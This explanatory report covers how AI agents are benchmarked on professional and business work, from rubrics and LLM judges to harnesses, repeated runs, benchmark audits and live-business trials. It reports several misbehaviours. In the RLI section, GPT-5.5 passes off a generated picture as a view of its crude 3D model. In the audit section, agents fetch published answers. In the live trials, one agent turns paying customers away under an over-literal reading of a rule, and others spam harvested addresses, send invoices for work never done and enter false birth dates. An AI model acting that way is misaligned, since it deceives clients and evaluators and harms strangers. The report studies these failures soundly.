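FinProBench's results show why benchmarks should grade good professional work too. Real documents by professionals scored an average of 73.7 out of 100, and three agents scored between 69.6 and 70.3. With only 20 tasks, these differences could be chance. But most of the professionals' documents would probably fall short of a pass mark of 90, so an agent that fell short of it would not necessarily be working below professional standard. Some of the lost points may have come from using a general rubric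 for each occupation. Wang and colleagues chose general rubrics because a rubric derived from one professional's document would favour that document almost by definition.

The final test is whether different graders agree. FinProBench used no practitioners as graders, only four LLM judges from the GPT, DeepSeek, Qwen and Gemini families. The judges agreed on 89.5% of verdicts, with a kappa of 0.76. This is good, but it partly reflects selection, because the method revises or removes requirements with a kappa below 0.75.

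Agreement between models is a poor substitute for agreement with people. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, had a model rewrite the parts of a rubric on which five LLM judges disagreed most. On a set of news summaries, the judges then agreed with one another noticeably more, but their agreement with human experts did not detectably change. On medical conversations and everyday dialogue, the rewriting had no clear effect on either kind of agreement. These texts are much shorter than most business deliverables, but the same problem could affect any rubric that a designer tests only on models. On the Monday list, four judges might all accept a receptionist as a suitable contact when every salesperson would object.

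### How 94% partial credit becomes 29% completion

Suppose a rubric has 20 requirements, and the agent meets each one 94% of the time, independently of the others. Its average partial credit is 94%, but the chance that it meets all 20 is

0.94²⁰ = 0.29

so its completion rate is 29%. With 40 requirements, it would be 8%. The agent is no worse at any single requirement, but there are more chances for something to go wrong.

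The completion rate depends heavily on the pass mark. If success means meeting at least 18 of the 20 requirements, the same agent completes 89% of the tasks. *StartupBench* sets the pass mark at 90 points and reports a completion rate of about 30%. With 20 equally weighted, independent requirements, an agent could reach that rate by meeting each one about 83% of the time.

Real failures are seldom independent. If the agent opens an out-of-date customer file at the start, several requirements may fail together, while on another Monday nothing goes wrong. Suppose the agent meets each requirement 99% of the time on four tasks out of five, and only 74% of the time on the fifth. The average is still 94%, but the completion rate is now

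0.8 × 0.99²⁰ + 0.2 × 0.74²⁰ = 0.65

or 65%. In the extreme case, in which the agent either meets every requirement or misses them all, completion equals partial credit at 94%.

A persistent weakness has the opposite effect. For example, the agent missed the customer-database check every Monday, so it never completed the job. A benchmark therefore needs to report both figures, and preferably how many requirements the agent missed on each failed task.

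The four high-scoring agent set-ups in EverydayBench lost points on 57% of the parts of their deliverables, and none passed more than 55% of the tasks. But 72% of the parts that lost points lost only one out of five, so many of the failures were probably close to acceptable, unlike most of the failures in TheAgentCompany's 2025 results.

### Giving the rubric to an LLM judge

An LLM judge can apply the same rubric far more cheaply than a person. Dücker and colleagues at the data company Handshake AI built a judge called Gandalf and compared it with three others. Running on Gemini 3 Flash, a fairly cheap model, Gandalf graded all 24 banking tasks for $9.81, about 41 cents each. A banker who spent two minutes on each requirement would need more than three hours per task.

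The judges differ in what they can see. Gandalf works on a copy of the agent's workspace, where it can open a spreadsheet and follow a formula but can't alter the original. Archipelago, the judge used in APEX-Agents, reads text extracted from the files that changed. AutoRubric reads only the record of the agent's actions. Dücker and colleagues compared their verdicts with people's, first on the banking work and then on 24 personal-assistant tasks such as sending messages and booking appointments:

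| Judge | Evidence it uses | Wrong verdicts, banking | Wrong verdicts, personal assistance |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Gandalf | Files in their original format, and the agent's tools | 9.2% | 5.3% |
| AutoRubric | Record of the agent's actions | 11.1% | 7.6% |
| Archipelago | Text extracted from changed files | 10.3% | 21.8% |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | Files, read in a fixed series of steps | 18.5% | 19.8% |

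Opening the original files helped surprisingly little on the banking tasks. On the personal-assistant tasks, a judge often had to know whether a message had been sent. Text from files was a poor guide to this, but the record of actions was nearly as good as Gandalf's full access. This suggests that a judge needs direct evidence of whatever it is grading, so it has to open a slide to grade how the slide looks. Even with direct evidence, Gandalf was wrong on 16.1% of visual checks and 15.4% of checks that traced a figure between files, compared with 4.8% of checks on a single stated value.

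Small error rates can also add up. If a judge wrongly fails 5% of the requirements that an agent has met, a perfect deliverable with 20 requirements has only a 36% chance of passing all of them. Lowering the pass mark helps, but it lets more real faults through.

Grading each requirement in its own session, as StartupBench does, may be unnecessary. Gandalf found unmet requirements slightly more accurately when it graded 16 per session instead of 64. Reducing the number to four brought no further improvement and nearly tripled the cost. StartupBench compared its method with a single overall judgement, not with grading in small groups.

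There is good evidence that the best judges are about as accurate as people on clear requirements. Peng and colleagues used about 500 hours of skilled human labour to label 2,458 verdicts on research reports and coding agents' work. On a measure that gives equal weight to met and unmet requirements, the best judge scored 94.7 on the reports, while human annotators averaged 94.5 against the final labels. On the coding work, where the record of a run was about seven times as long as a report, the best judge scored 89.4 and people 90.5. In one error, the judge noticed that a coding agent had rightly refused to reveal a password-like key but missed that the agent had disclosed a confidential instruction while refusing.

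In EverydayBench, the judge also agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. Two people scoring the same parts of deliverables had a kappa of 0.642, and the judge's average kappa with them was 0.628. Programs checked the arithmetic for the judge, and a separate step checked each claim against the web page the agent had cited. When the team planted errors in the agents' work, such as a changed price, the full system caught 90.7% of them.

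An expensive judge may not be necessary. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* found that small models graded exam answers much as the most expensive ones did when they had the rubric. Without it, scores rose and the judges disagreed more. However, nearly all of the rubrics' benefit came from the official answer they included, and a business task such as the Monday list has no official answer.

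Repeating the grading can show that a judge is consistent, but not that it is correct. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, one judge graded 510 requirements five times each and gave the same verdict every time on 99.2% of them. This rules out much random variation, but a judge that always overlooks the same fault would be just as consistent.

### The RLI test of an automated judge

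Most of these comparisons don't test whether a judge stays accurate as agents improve. The banking work in Dücker and colleagues' comparison, for example, came from Gemini 2.5 Pro and GLM-5, which newer models have overtaken. The Center for AI Safety ran such a test on RLI, and the results were troubling.

It built a judge from a leading AI agent that opened the agent's and the professional's deliverables in real applications, inspected them as a client would, and decided whether the client would accept the agent's work. The team then calibrated the judge on four earlier systems: Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and Manus 1.6 Max. Human graders had accepted 3.3% of their deliverables, so the team adjusted a single threshold until the judge accepted about the same share. Finally, it applied the judge to two newer models without changing the threshold. The project counts below follow from the percentages:

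| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the judge | Overestimate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Four earlier systems combined | 3.3% | About 3% | About 1× |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% (15 projects) | 17.9% (43 projects) | 2.9× |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% (20 projects) | 18.8% (45 projects) | 2.3× |

People must have rejected at least 28 of the 43 GPT-5.5 deliverables that the judge accepted. The overestimate persisted when the team tried other reasonable thresholds.

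The matching 3% figures make the calibration look stronger than it was. It matched only the number of deliverables accepted, not which ones, so a judge that passed 30 bad deliverables and failed 30 good ones would have seemed accurate. Most of the earlier systems' work was also plainly inadequate, so the calibration included few deliverables that look professional but have hidden faults.

The Center for AI Safety says that judging this work takes the same skills as doing it. The judge has to open the project in professional software, use the software competently and notice what a client would notice, and agents are still weak at this. In one project, a client supplied a scanned floor plan, photographs and measurements, and wanted a new plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 built a crude, misshapen 3D model with no surface textures, then used an image generator to make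 an attractive picture of a bathroom and delivered it as though it were a view of the model. A judge had to open the 3D file to discover the substitution.

This explanation is plausible, but the bathroom is only one example and doesn't show how often the judge failed in this way. A direct test would have a person open each 3D model and give the judge pictures of it from several angles. If the overestimate shrank, difficulty with the software would be a large part of the cause. If it didn't, the judge may have lower standards than a client.

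GDPval's automated grader, based on GPT-5, has a similar weakness. It agreed with human experts 66% of the time, five percentage points less than the experts agreed with one another, and it did worse on the stronger OpenAI models. Patwardhan and colleagues suggest this is because models favour their own output. That probably does not fully explain the errors in RLI, where the judge overrated work by models from both OpenAI and Anthropic. Patwardhan and colleagues also found that human experts agreed less about stronger models, whose work is harder to tell from a professional's.

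The RLI judge still ranked the systems much as people did, with a Spearman correlation of 0.90, where 1 means the same order. With so few systems, much of this agreement probably comes from placing the two new models above the four old ones. The judge put Opus 4.8 ahead of GPT-5.5 by two projects, while people put it ahead by five. The judge is therefore useful for detecting a large improvement, but a company that relied on the judge's 17.9% for GPT-5.5 would expect almost three times as much usable work as people found.

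A generous judge could still save human graders a lot of time if it rarely rejects good work. People would then need to grade only the 43 GPT-5.5 projects it accepted, which would take three graders about 25 hours in total instead of 137. They would also have to check a random sample of the rejected projects to see whether the judge had missed good ones. The team would need a fresh sample for every new model, since the judge's results on the four earlier systems did not predict its errors on the next two.

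## Running the agents, repeating the runs and auditing the results

The same model can score quite differently depending on the harness, tools, time limit, budget and reasoning effort (how much the model thinks before it acts) that the evaluator chooses. Scores also vary by chance, since an agent may prepare a good clinic list on one attempt and a bad one on the next from the same files.

### How RLI changed its set-up

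Brand and Burnham report that RLI's first agents had one hour per project and little relevant software on their computers. Agents that operated a Linux desktop couldn't run Photoshop, so they used less capable substitutes. Agents that typed commands relied heavily on a few media generators, one of which was bad at drawing text in videos. A client would rightly reject an advertisement with garbled lettering, but the fault would lie with the video generator, not the model under test.

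Scale AI gives the early spending limit as $30 a project. For the results of July 2026, the Center for AI Safety was far more generous:

| | Early set-up | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Time per project | One hour | Up to 24 hours |
| Harness | A desktop environment, a command-line harness, or a commercial agent such as Manus | Claude Code for Anthropic's models and Codex for OpenAI's, each with an added tool for operating a desktop |
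| Software | Little preinstalled | More than 30 professional applications |
| Spending limit per project | $30 | $50, or $150 for Fable 5 |
| Review before delivery | None by a separate agent | A critic agent |

The critic was especially useful because agents tend to overrate their own work. The Center for AI Safety had this separate agent open the files, take screenshots and compare the result with the brief. The first agent then revised its work until the critic had no more objections or the money ran out. A critic can miss the same faults as an LLM judge, but catching even some faults improves the work.

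The published comparison doesn't include an older model in the new set-up, so it can't show how much of the rise from 4.2% to 15.8% came from the set-up. The set-up probably accounted for less than half. RLI's testers had already extended the time limit and added software when Claude Opus 4.5 scored only about 4%. OpenAI's result went from 2.5% with GPT-5.2 to 6.3% with GPT-5.5, so a newer model and a better set-up together added less than four points. Running Opus 4.6 again with 24 hours and a critic would measure the set-up's effect more directly.

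Fable 5 had a larger budget because it costs more to run, and the Center for AI Safety set both limits so that few projects would reach them. If Fable 5 had spent the full $150 on all 240 projects, its 38 successes would have cost $36,000, or about $950 each, compared with an average of $633 per project when a person did the work. The true cost was presumably lower, but a spending limit gives a buyer little idea how much lower, so benchmarks should publish what each agent actually spent.

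### A common harness or each model's best

StartupBench runs every model in the same harness to isolate the model's effect, but a harness can suit one model better than another. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested how well four models followed a bank's conduct rules in five harnesses, with 156 cases for each combination. Qwen3.8-flash-next handled 93.6% of cases correctly in a harness that included a reviewer, the best result of the four models. It handled only 82.1% correctly in a harness where it had to search for the rules, the worst result of the four. The margins of error of closely ranked models overlap, so the exact ranking is uncertain, but the fall in Qwen3.8-flash-next's score is too large to put down to chance.

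The other approach is to run each model in the harness in which it performs best, as RLI now does. This is closer to what a customer buys, since developers sell their models with a harness, but the score then reflects the model and harness together. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites two scores for Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Pro, a test of software repair: 45.9% in a standard harness and 55.4% in Anthropic's own Claude Code. A reader who didn't know the harnesses differed might mistake that gap for the difference between two generations of a model.

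Many reported harness effects may be partly luck, because evaluators usually run each combination of model and harness only once. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in three coding harnesses and then repeated runs with nothing changed. On the 45 hardest tasks, changing the harness altered the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, and so did rerunning the same harness. In a test closer to office work, they had one model edit spreadsheets. Its six scores across the three harnesses ranged from 87.0% to 88.8%, and the lowest and highest came from the same harness.

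Liu and Han did find that the harness had some real effects, but the direction depended on the model. With one model, the OpenCode harness trailed the other two by 8 to 9 points, apparently because it didn't resume responses that had reached a length limit. With another model, it led one of them by 14 points. A company therefore can't pick the best harness from tests on a model it doesn't plan to use.

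Differences between harnesses look larger in *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026), which tested seven of them on tasks such as cleaning sales data and collecting application documents. The share of tasks that GLM-5.3 completed in full differed by 13.5 points between the best and worst harnesses. But each harness was run only once, and chance alone would produce a fairly large gap between the best and worst of seven equally good harnesses. A more useful test is to choose the best harness for each model on some tasks and then try it on others. This raised full completion by only about 2.5 to 2.7 points over using one good harness for every model.

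The choice of model usually affects scores more than the choice of harness. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), which pools results from many benchmarks, the gap between the best and worst models was 5.2 times the gap between the best and worst harnesses. The harness can have a much larger effect on cost than on scores. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) cites a case in which Claude Opus 4.5 read 65 times as much text in one harness as in another and scored 5.7 points lower.

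*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) recommends using several common harnesses when comparing models, and treating the harness as part of the product when judging a deployment. This seems right. The sales manager at the dental-software firm should care most about how the exact product she would buy scores with the budget she would give it. RLI's July results are only a rough guide to that score, because a customer who subscribes to Claude Code doesn't automatically get RLI's critic, its 30 applications or $150 to spend on each job.

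### Twenty runs of the same task

A harness can also affect how consistently an agent works. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) ran three models three times each on 36 research and development tasks. Changing the harness barely affected the best of the three scores but affected the average more, especially for one model. A benchmark that runs each task once can't distinguish an agent that always completes the same 30% of tasks from one that has a 30% chance of completing any task. The first agent is much more useful, because a company can learn which jobs to give it.

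The usual measure of consistency is pass^k, the share of tasks on which an agent succeeds in all of k separate runs. If there are M tasks and the agent's chance of success on them is p₁, p₂ and so on, then

pass^k = (p₁ᵏ + p₂ᵏ + … + p_Mᵏ) ÷ M

If an agent has a 95% chance of preparing a good clinic list each Monday, its chance of doing so 20 Mondays in a row is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

ThinkingBox measures this directly on 507 customer service and staff support tasks from five fictional organisations, including a hotel group, an insurer and a bank. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* explains that the software restores the same starting records before every run. A language model plays the person asking for help, and a program compares the final records with the correct ones. In one task, a hotel guest's request for a quiet room must appear in the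 booking.

The evidence of demand is moderately good. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) based the tasks in *One Success Isn't Reliability* on a confidential collection of support cases from real companies and replaced all the records with invented ones. They don't claim that the tasks are a representative sample of business work.

Microsoft ran 12 models 20 times on every task. GPT-5.4 had the highest average, succeeding in 65.36% of single runs, but it passed all 20 runs on only 25.25% of the tasks. If it had had the same 65.36% chance on every task, the figure would have been far lower still:

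0.6536²⁰ = 0.0002, or 0.02%

At that rate, the expected number of tasks with 20 successes in 20 runs is about 0.1, but GPT-5.4 had 128, so its successes cluster in certain tasks. It failed every run on another 45 tasks and succeeded in some runs on the remaining 334, where its average success rate was about 61%.

A later edition of the results has 18 models and shows how much an average can hide:

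| Model | Success on a single run | Tasks passed in all 20 runs | Tasks passed in some runs | Tasks never passed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 160 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | 334 | 45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 129 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 68 | 408 | 31 |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 perform almost equally on a single run, but GPT-6 Astra passed every run on more than three times as many tasks. It is the better choice for a company that can't check each result. If checking is easy and a failed attempt does no harm, Kimi-K3 may be better, since it solved 476 of the 507 tasks at least once. But many of these tasks involve refunds, bookings or access to company systems, where a failed attempt can cause errors that somebody has to fix before the next one.

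An agent with a true success rate of 86% would succeed in all 20 runs about one time in twenty, so 20 successes in a row don't prove that an agent is perfectly reliable. The runs also varied, because the simulated customer worded its replies differently each time. This makes the test more realistic, though Li and colleagues kept the customer cooperative and gave it a fixed goal.

Published pass^k figures can also differ because they use different formulas. For GPT-5.4, Li and colleagues report a pass^20 of 30.62%, while Microsoft's figure is 25.25%, although both are consistent with the same 128 tasks. Li and colleagues raise the agent's observed success rate on each task to the 20th power, so a task with 19 successes out of 20 contributes 0.95²⁰, or 0.36. Microsoft counts that task as zero. The table uses the stricter count, which is easier to interpret.

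### What a sample of 240 can show

Fable 5 succeeded on 38 of RLI's 240 projects, or 15.8%. With a different set of 240 similar projects, it would probably have had a somewhat different score. A common way to calculate the uncertainty is the Wilson interval, which works better than the simplest formula when the success rate is low. If p is the observed rate, n is the number of projects, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval, then the limits are

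(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For Fable 5, this comes to

(0.166 ± 0.047) ÷ 1.016 = 0.118 and 0.210

so the plausible range is about 12% to 21%. The interval doesn't allow for mistakes by the graders. It also applies only to projects like RLI's.

Such a sample can reliably distinguish two agents only if the difference between them is large. If each agent attempts a separate set of 240 projects, a test at the usual 5% significance threshold has a four-in-five chance of detecting a rise from 8% to about 17%, or from 16% to about 26%. It will often miss smaller real improvements.

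RLI's agents all attempt the same projects, so an evaluator can compare two agents by looking only at the projects where one succeeded and the other failed. Fable 5 succeeded on 38 projects and Opus 4.8 on 20. Even if they never succeeded on the same project, a split this uneven would happen by chance only about one time in 40 if the agents were equally good. Any shared successes would make the evidence stronger, so Fable 5's lead is probably real.

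GPT-5.5 succeeded on 15 projects and Opus 4.8 on 20, a gap too small to show convincingly that Opus 4.8 is better at this work. The evidence would be strongest if Opus 4.8 had succeeded on the same 15 projects and five more, but two equal agents would have a one-in-16 chance of splitting five projects five to nothing, and the usual threshold is one in 20. Closer comparisons between agents require the result for each project, because the totals don't show how many projects both agents succeeded on.

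Liu and Han give similar figures for coding tasks. With 45 tasks, an evaluator would detect a difference of a dozen points between two harnesses only about half the time. With 445 tasks, the evaluator would detect a difference of about five points 80% of the time.

Repeating runs does little to make an average score more precise. With one run of each ThinkingBox task, GPT-5.4's score would have a margin of error of about 4.1 points. With 20 runs of each, the margin is still about 3.1 points, because the benchmark has only 507 tasks and another set might be easier or harder. Running 10,140 different tasks once each would take the same number of runs and reduce the margin to about 0.9 points. A benchmark designer who wants a precise average should therefore spend money on more tasks, but one who wants to know whether an agent is dependable has to run the same tasks repeatedly. A sensible compromise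 is to run every task once and a random sample of tasks ten or twenty times.

### Checking the benchmark itself

More tasks and more runs don't help if the tasks are broken. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which covers task validity, grading validity and reporting. A task is valid if all agents with the ability the benchmark is meant to test, and only those agents, can complete it. A grade is valid if it is positive exactly when the agent has completed the task. Of ten popular benchmarks, seven had faulty tasks, seven had faulty grading, and none met every reporting requirement.

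Some teams now apply the checklist to their own work. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) reports how its benchmark meets the requirements and acknowledges that its main gap is the lack of a comparison with human researchers.

An audit can begin by testing an agent that does nothing. Zhu and colleagues found that such an agent passed 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, and beat a real agent based on GPT-4o. It passed because some tasks involved requests that airline policy forbids, and for those the grader checked only that the records hadn't changed. On the Monday job, an agent that submitted an empty spreadsheet and sent no emails could earn points under a careless rubric for listing no existing customers and emailing no clinics. The sales manager's firm could also submit last week's list unchanged, and a score of 80% would mean that the rubric mostly checks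 the format.

Next, an expert who didn't write the task should solve it with the same files and instructions as the agent. Yao and colleagues ran a reference solution on each of their 300 tasks and confirmed that it received full marks. This shows the grader accepts at least one good answer, but whoever wrote the solution may have known things the request leaves out. Experts are especially likely to leave their assumptions unstated, as Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*.

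Their audit suggests that such problems are common. They had an AI agent inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks for missing instructions, unsuitable computer environments and faulty grading. It found major problems in 25.7% of all tasks, 20.6% of tasks that tested agents and tool use, and 38.4% of tasks based on professional work. The last figure comes from 1,160 tasks in eight benchmarks and shouldn't be applied to RLI or GDPval, because the audit left out benchmarks with inherently subjective grading.

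The auditor also makes mistakes. On three benchmarks where others had already listed faults, between 52% and 71% of its findings at least partly matched the lists. Its true accuracy is probably higher because the lists were incomplete, but it also missed some known faults. The 25.7% is therefore a rough estimate, though even half that rate would matter when comparing agents whose scores differ by a few points. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) has firmer evidence on a smaller scale. The makers of a benchmark with 102 scientific tasks confirmed 12 defects in it, some of which made tasks impossible.

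Removing the flagged tasks raised average scores by nearly 10% on each of two coding benchmarks and changed some rankings. Part of that rise could have occurred even if the flags were wrong, because removing tasks raises the average if the auditor tends to flag hard ones. A human expert should therefore confirm the serious findings before anyone deletes a task.

Wang and colleagues' auditor found more faults when it could also read the records of agents' runs. A person should read a sample of these records too, including some from runs that passed. The record of a failure may show that a website was down, that the grader rejected a good answer, or that the agent did the work badly. In one of Yao and colleagues' tasks, an agent had to collect people's application documents. It downloaded a person's new CV but overlooked a declaration that was still valid, recorded it as missing, and sent an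 unnecessary reminder. It then checked its saved files and found nothing wrong. Its register and reminder matched, so a grader who looked only at those might have missed the mistake.

Simulated people can also cause failures, and an agent can't be blamed for failing if a customer gives it an invented account detail. Li and colleagues used two language models to check 19,390 replies from ThinkingBox's simulated customer, and the models flagged 6.3% for unsupported or contradictory claims. Human reviewers confirmed only about half of a sample of these flags, so the real rate may be nearer 3%.

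Records of successful runs can reveal that an agent got the right result in the wrong way, which readers can't detect from the score alone. Zhu and colleagues found that SWE-Lancer, the benchmark that counts freelance payments, didn't properly separate agents from its grading materials. An agent could have scored 100%, and appeared to earn every dollar, without doing any of the jobs.

Agents can also find the answer on the web. In early runs by Liu and Han, DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published solution to the task in 71% of their attempts. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off web access. A benchmark of business workflows often can't do that, because tasks such as researching dental clinics require the web. RLI instead blocks sites where its freelancers' original work is available, but Brand and Burnham note that other sites may hold copies. An auditor can search the records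 for visits to such pages.

The record of a run doesn't show whether the model saw the answer during training. The best protection is to keep some tasks private, which also lets a designer compare an agent's scores on the public and private tasks. RLI has published only 10 of its 240 projects and GDPval 220 of its 1,320 tasks, while APEX-Agents has published all 480. If GDPval's public and private tasks are equally difficult and an agent scores near 50%, chance is unlikely to explain a lead of more than about seven percentage points on the public tasks. RLI's ten public projects are far too few for this comparison.

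Outsiders can't look for faults in tasks they can't see, and reviewers already have too little public information about some benchmarks. In October 2026, *The Epoch Brief* reported that Epoch AI had reviewed eight benchmarks and rated one as verified and three as flawed, but lacked enough information to judge the other four (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). A benchmark team can reduce this problem by letting an independent auditor read the private tasks and a sample of the runs in confidence, then publishing the number of faults the auditor found.

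## Giving agents real money and real customers

Rubrics, experts and LLM judges are all substitutes for a real customer. A more direct test is to give an agent some money and a way to take payments, let it sell something to the public, and measure how much money it has at the end. Few companies have run such trials, and their agents have usually made so few sales that profit is a poor measure of ability.

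### Fifteen businesses and twelve sales

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by having them run businesses, published *Make Me a Million-Bench* (MMM-Bench) on 5 December 2026. In it, three models each started five businesses. Faisal's *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (2026) reports that every business began with $1,000 on 30 November and ran for 77 hours. 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026) gives the same capital and duration.

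The agents came up with their own business ideas, built websites and bought advertisements. Each business had a US bank account, a debit card, email and a way to take card payments. Andon Labs banned unsolicited sales messages and required easy refunds and delivery within 24 hours. It also barred the businesses from selling anything a customer could get just by asking a chatbot.

The scoreboard lists these results, arranged here from the smallest loss to the largest:

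| Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Gemini 4 Neon |
|---|---|---|
| Tacky & Bright: no sales, −$95 | Exhibit Volume: no sales, −$18 | Pine & Crew: no sales, −$130 |
| Translated by Tomorrow: 1 sale, −$104 | Shack Atlas: no sales, −$30 | ClearLoad: 1 sale, −$265 |
| Rescheck Desk: 4 sales, −$134 | Nolan Drawing Office: no sales, −$64 | Hearthwish: no sales, −$273 |
| Santa Picked Up: 4 sales, −$177 | Jolly Take: no sales, −$81 | Giltpost: no sales, −$303 |
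| Same Day Funeral Programs: 2 sales, −$503 | Gathered Portrait: no sales, −$254 | DayRun Print: no sales, −$311 |
| **Average: −$203** | **Average: −$89** | **Average: −$256** |

Every business lost money, $2,742 in all. Faisal reports revenue of $697.91 for Claude and $128 for Gemini. An AI-written summary in SnipVote's *Make Me a Million-Bench* (2026) says only Claude earned revenue, but ClearLoad's sale contradicts this.

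Each model's revenue plus its losses roughly equals what it spent. Claude spent about $342 per business and earned back 41 cents of every dollar. Gemini spent about $282 and earned back 9 cents. GPT-6.2 Astra spent only $89 per business, $65 of it on advertising.

Most of Claude's revenue came from two businesses, one selling energy-code reports that builders need for permits ($316) and the other selling same-day funeral programmes ($338). The funeral business had the highest revenue but also the largest loss, since it must have spent about $841 to get its two orders.

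All 12 sales came through Google ads. Claude turned 1.7% of clicks into purchases, while Faisal puts the typical rate for businesses run by people at about 4%. At 4%, with the same average order, Claude would have earned about $1,640 after spending $1,711. Its businesses could have come close to breaking even with more persuasive websites or better-targeted ads, if the extra orders had cost little to fill. But the 4% is a general figure, and people selling rush funeral programmes from a three-day-old website might not reach it.

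### Why the agent that sold nothing came first

MMM-Bench ranks models by average profit, so GPT-6.2 Astra won without selling anything. It asked for human help 21 times, refused to accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf, and read the 24-hour delivery rule so literally that it turned paying customers away. Faisal quotes Andon Labs as saying that Astra won by "calculating that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy". 新智元 adds that Astra reached this conclusion more from pessimism than from data.

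An agent that did nothing at all would have lost nothing and beaten all 15 businesses. Inactivity scored well in τ-bench because of faulty grading, but MMM-Bench's arithmetic is correct, and Astra's pessimism may have been justified. If an agent can't expect to recover its advertising costs within 77 hours, its best strategy on the benchmark is to spend as little as possible, though few business owners would try to maximize profit over such a short period.

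New businesses usually spend money before they earn any. Suppose an agent sells the Monday lead list as a subscription and spends $300 on advertisements to win two customers who each pay $50 a month. After 77 hours the business has lost $200, so a three-day trial would rank it below one that never opened. If both customers stay for a year, it makes a profit of $900. MMM-Bench's agents seem to have sold mainly one-off items, so few of their customers would have come back every month, but they also had to spend money to learn which advertisements worked.

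Luck also matters a lot when there are so few sales. A business that averages two sales every 77 hours will make none in about one trial in seven. Four more funeral orders at the same price would have put Claude ahead of Astra if they had cost little to fill. The ranking of those two models could easily be due to chance, especially as the funeral business accounts for half of Claude's total loss. Astra's lead over Gemini is more convincing, because only one Gemini business lost less than Astra's worst. The season may also have affected the results, since Santa Picked Up would probably have had fewer customers in January.

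MMM-Bench's most important omission is a human comparison group. Most people who started a business with $1,000 would probably also be losing money three days later. FDE-Gym compares business uplift with an expert's result, but MMM-Bench has no similar baseline for judging a loss of $203. It shows that these agents could not make a profit in 77 hours, but not that they are worse at it than people.

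### Spam and invoices for work never done

Bottleneck Labs, another company that experiments with agents, gave an agent more freedom in *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business*. The agent took over a working iPhone app for 24 hours with its own computer, $350 and an instruction to grow the business as much as possible. The number of users rose from 61 to 66, and the agent earned no new revenue.

The agent's cash fell by $99.50, the amount it paid for a campaign to recruit 50 testers. It recruited them to raise the user count and set up the campaign to encourage them to buy the app. Bottleneck Labs puts the total loss at $447, so most of it was presumably the cost of running the model. The agent also sent existing test users a lot of email and changed the app's price six times in the last 12 hours, finally making it free.

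Some of the agent's problems had little to do with business sense. Errors kept it from advertising through Apple and Meta, other websites blocked it as a bot, and it lost three hours to a computer crash. One of its payment cards didn't work because of a fault that Bottleneck Labs had missed. A person would have had fewer of these problems, so the trial tested the agent's access to ordinary commercial services as much as its ability to sell.

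Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a larger trial, in which seven models each had $300 and 72 hours to make as much money as they could. Their only income was $5 that Grok 4.5 paid itself. Almost all of them chose to stay inactive most of the time, and Muse did so for more than 40 hours straight.

The active periods were worse. Grok 4.5 started a CV-rewriting service and collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses from a public forum. One of them complained on the forum of getting about three messages a day. Qwen 3.8 sold software audits and sent out free reports that nobody had requested, until its email services cut it off. It then noticed that Stripe, a payment company, emails invoices to customers itself, and used this to send strangers 50 invoices totalling $12,350 for work it had not done. Grok did the same, for $81. When Bottleneck Labs found out,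 it stopped both agents and voided the invoices.

The lack of revenue is weak evidence about whether anyone wanted these services. The agents' advertisements appeared only 76 times, and 11 genuine visitors reached their websites. Even if each visitor had a 4% chance of buying something, 11 visitors would produce no sales about 64% of the time.

The trial gives a better idea of costs than MMM-Bench, whose results leave out the cost of computing. Running the seven models cost about $2,800, or $400 each, which is more than each agent had to spend. If MMM-Bench's agents cost as much to run, their average losses including computing would be about $490 to $660. This estimate is rough because the models differ in price and activity.

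### Counting harm as a result

If profit had been the only measure, Bottleneck Labs' trial could have rewarded some of the worst behaviour. Qwen sent 50 strangers invoices averaging $247, and if one of them had paid by mistake, Qwen would have ranked first among the seven agents. A live test should therefore count income only if, at a minimum, an independent customer agreed to buy something and then received it. This rule would also exclude the $5 that Grok paid itself.

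A live test should also report harm separately, including unwanted messages, false statements, improper invoices and promises the agent couldn't keep. A company that puts an agent in charge of sales will have to answer for all of these. Faisal reports that in MMM-Bench, Gemini twice entered invented birth dates on sign-up forms and promised customers things it did not yet have. Claude refused to give a false birth date. A ranking by profit gives Claude no credit for refusing, and would penalize it if the refusal had lost it a sale.

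The risk of harm also limits how freely anyone can run these tests. The job seekers had not agreed to take part in an experiment, and Bottleneck Labs could not reasonably let the agents continue just to collect complete data. Its figures therefore probably understate what the agents would have done without intervention.

Andon Labs' ban on unsolicited messages is a sensible protection, but it rules out an ordinary way of selling. The dental-software firm wants its Monday list so that its salespeople can contact clinics that haven't asked to hear from them. As a compromise, the agent could write such messages and a person could approve or reject each one before it goes out. The rejected messages would then show how much harm the agent would have done, without anyone receiving them. Reviewing hundreds of messages a day would take a lot of time, although the organisers would already learn much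 of what they need from the fact that the agent wrote so many.

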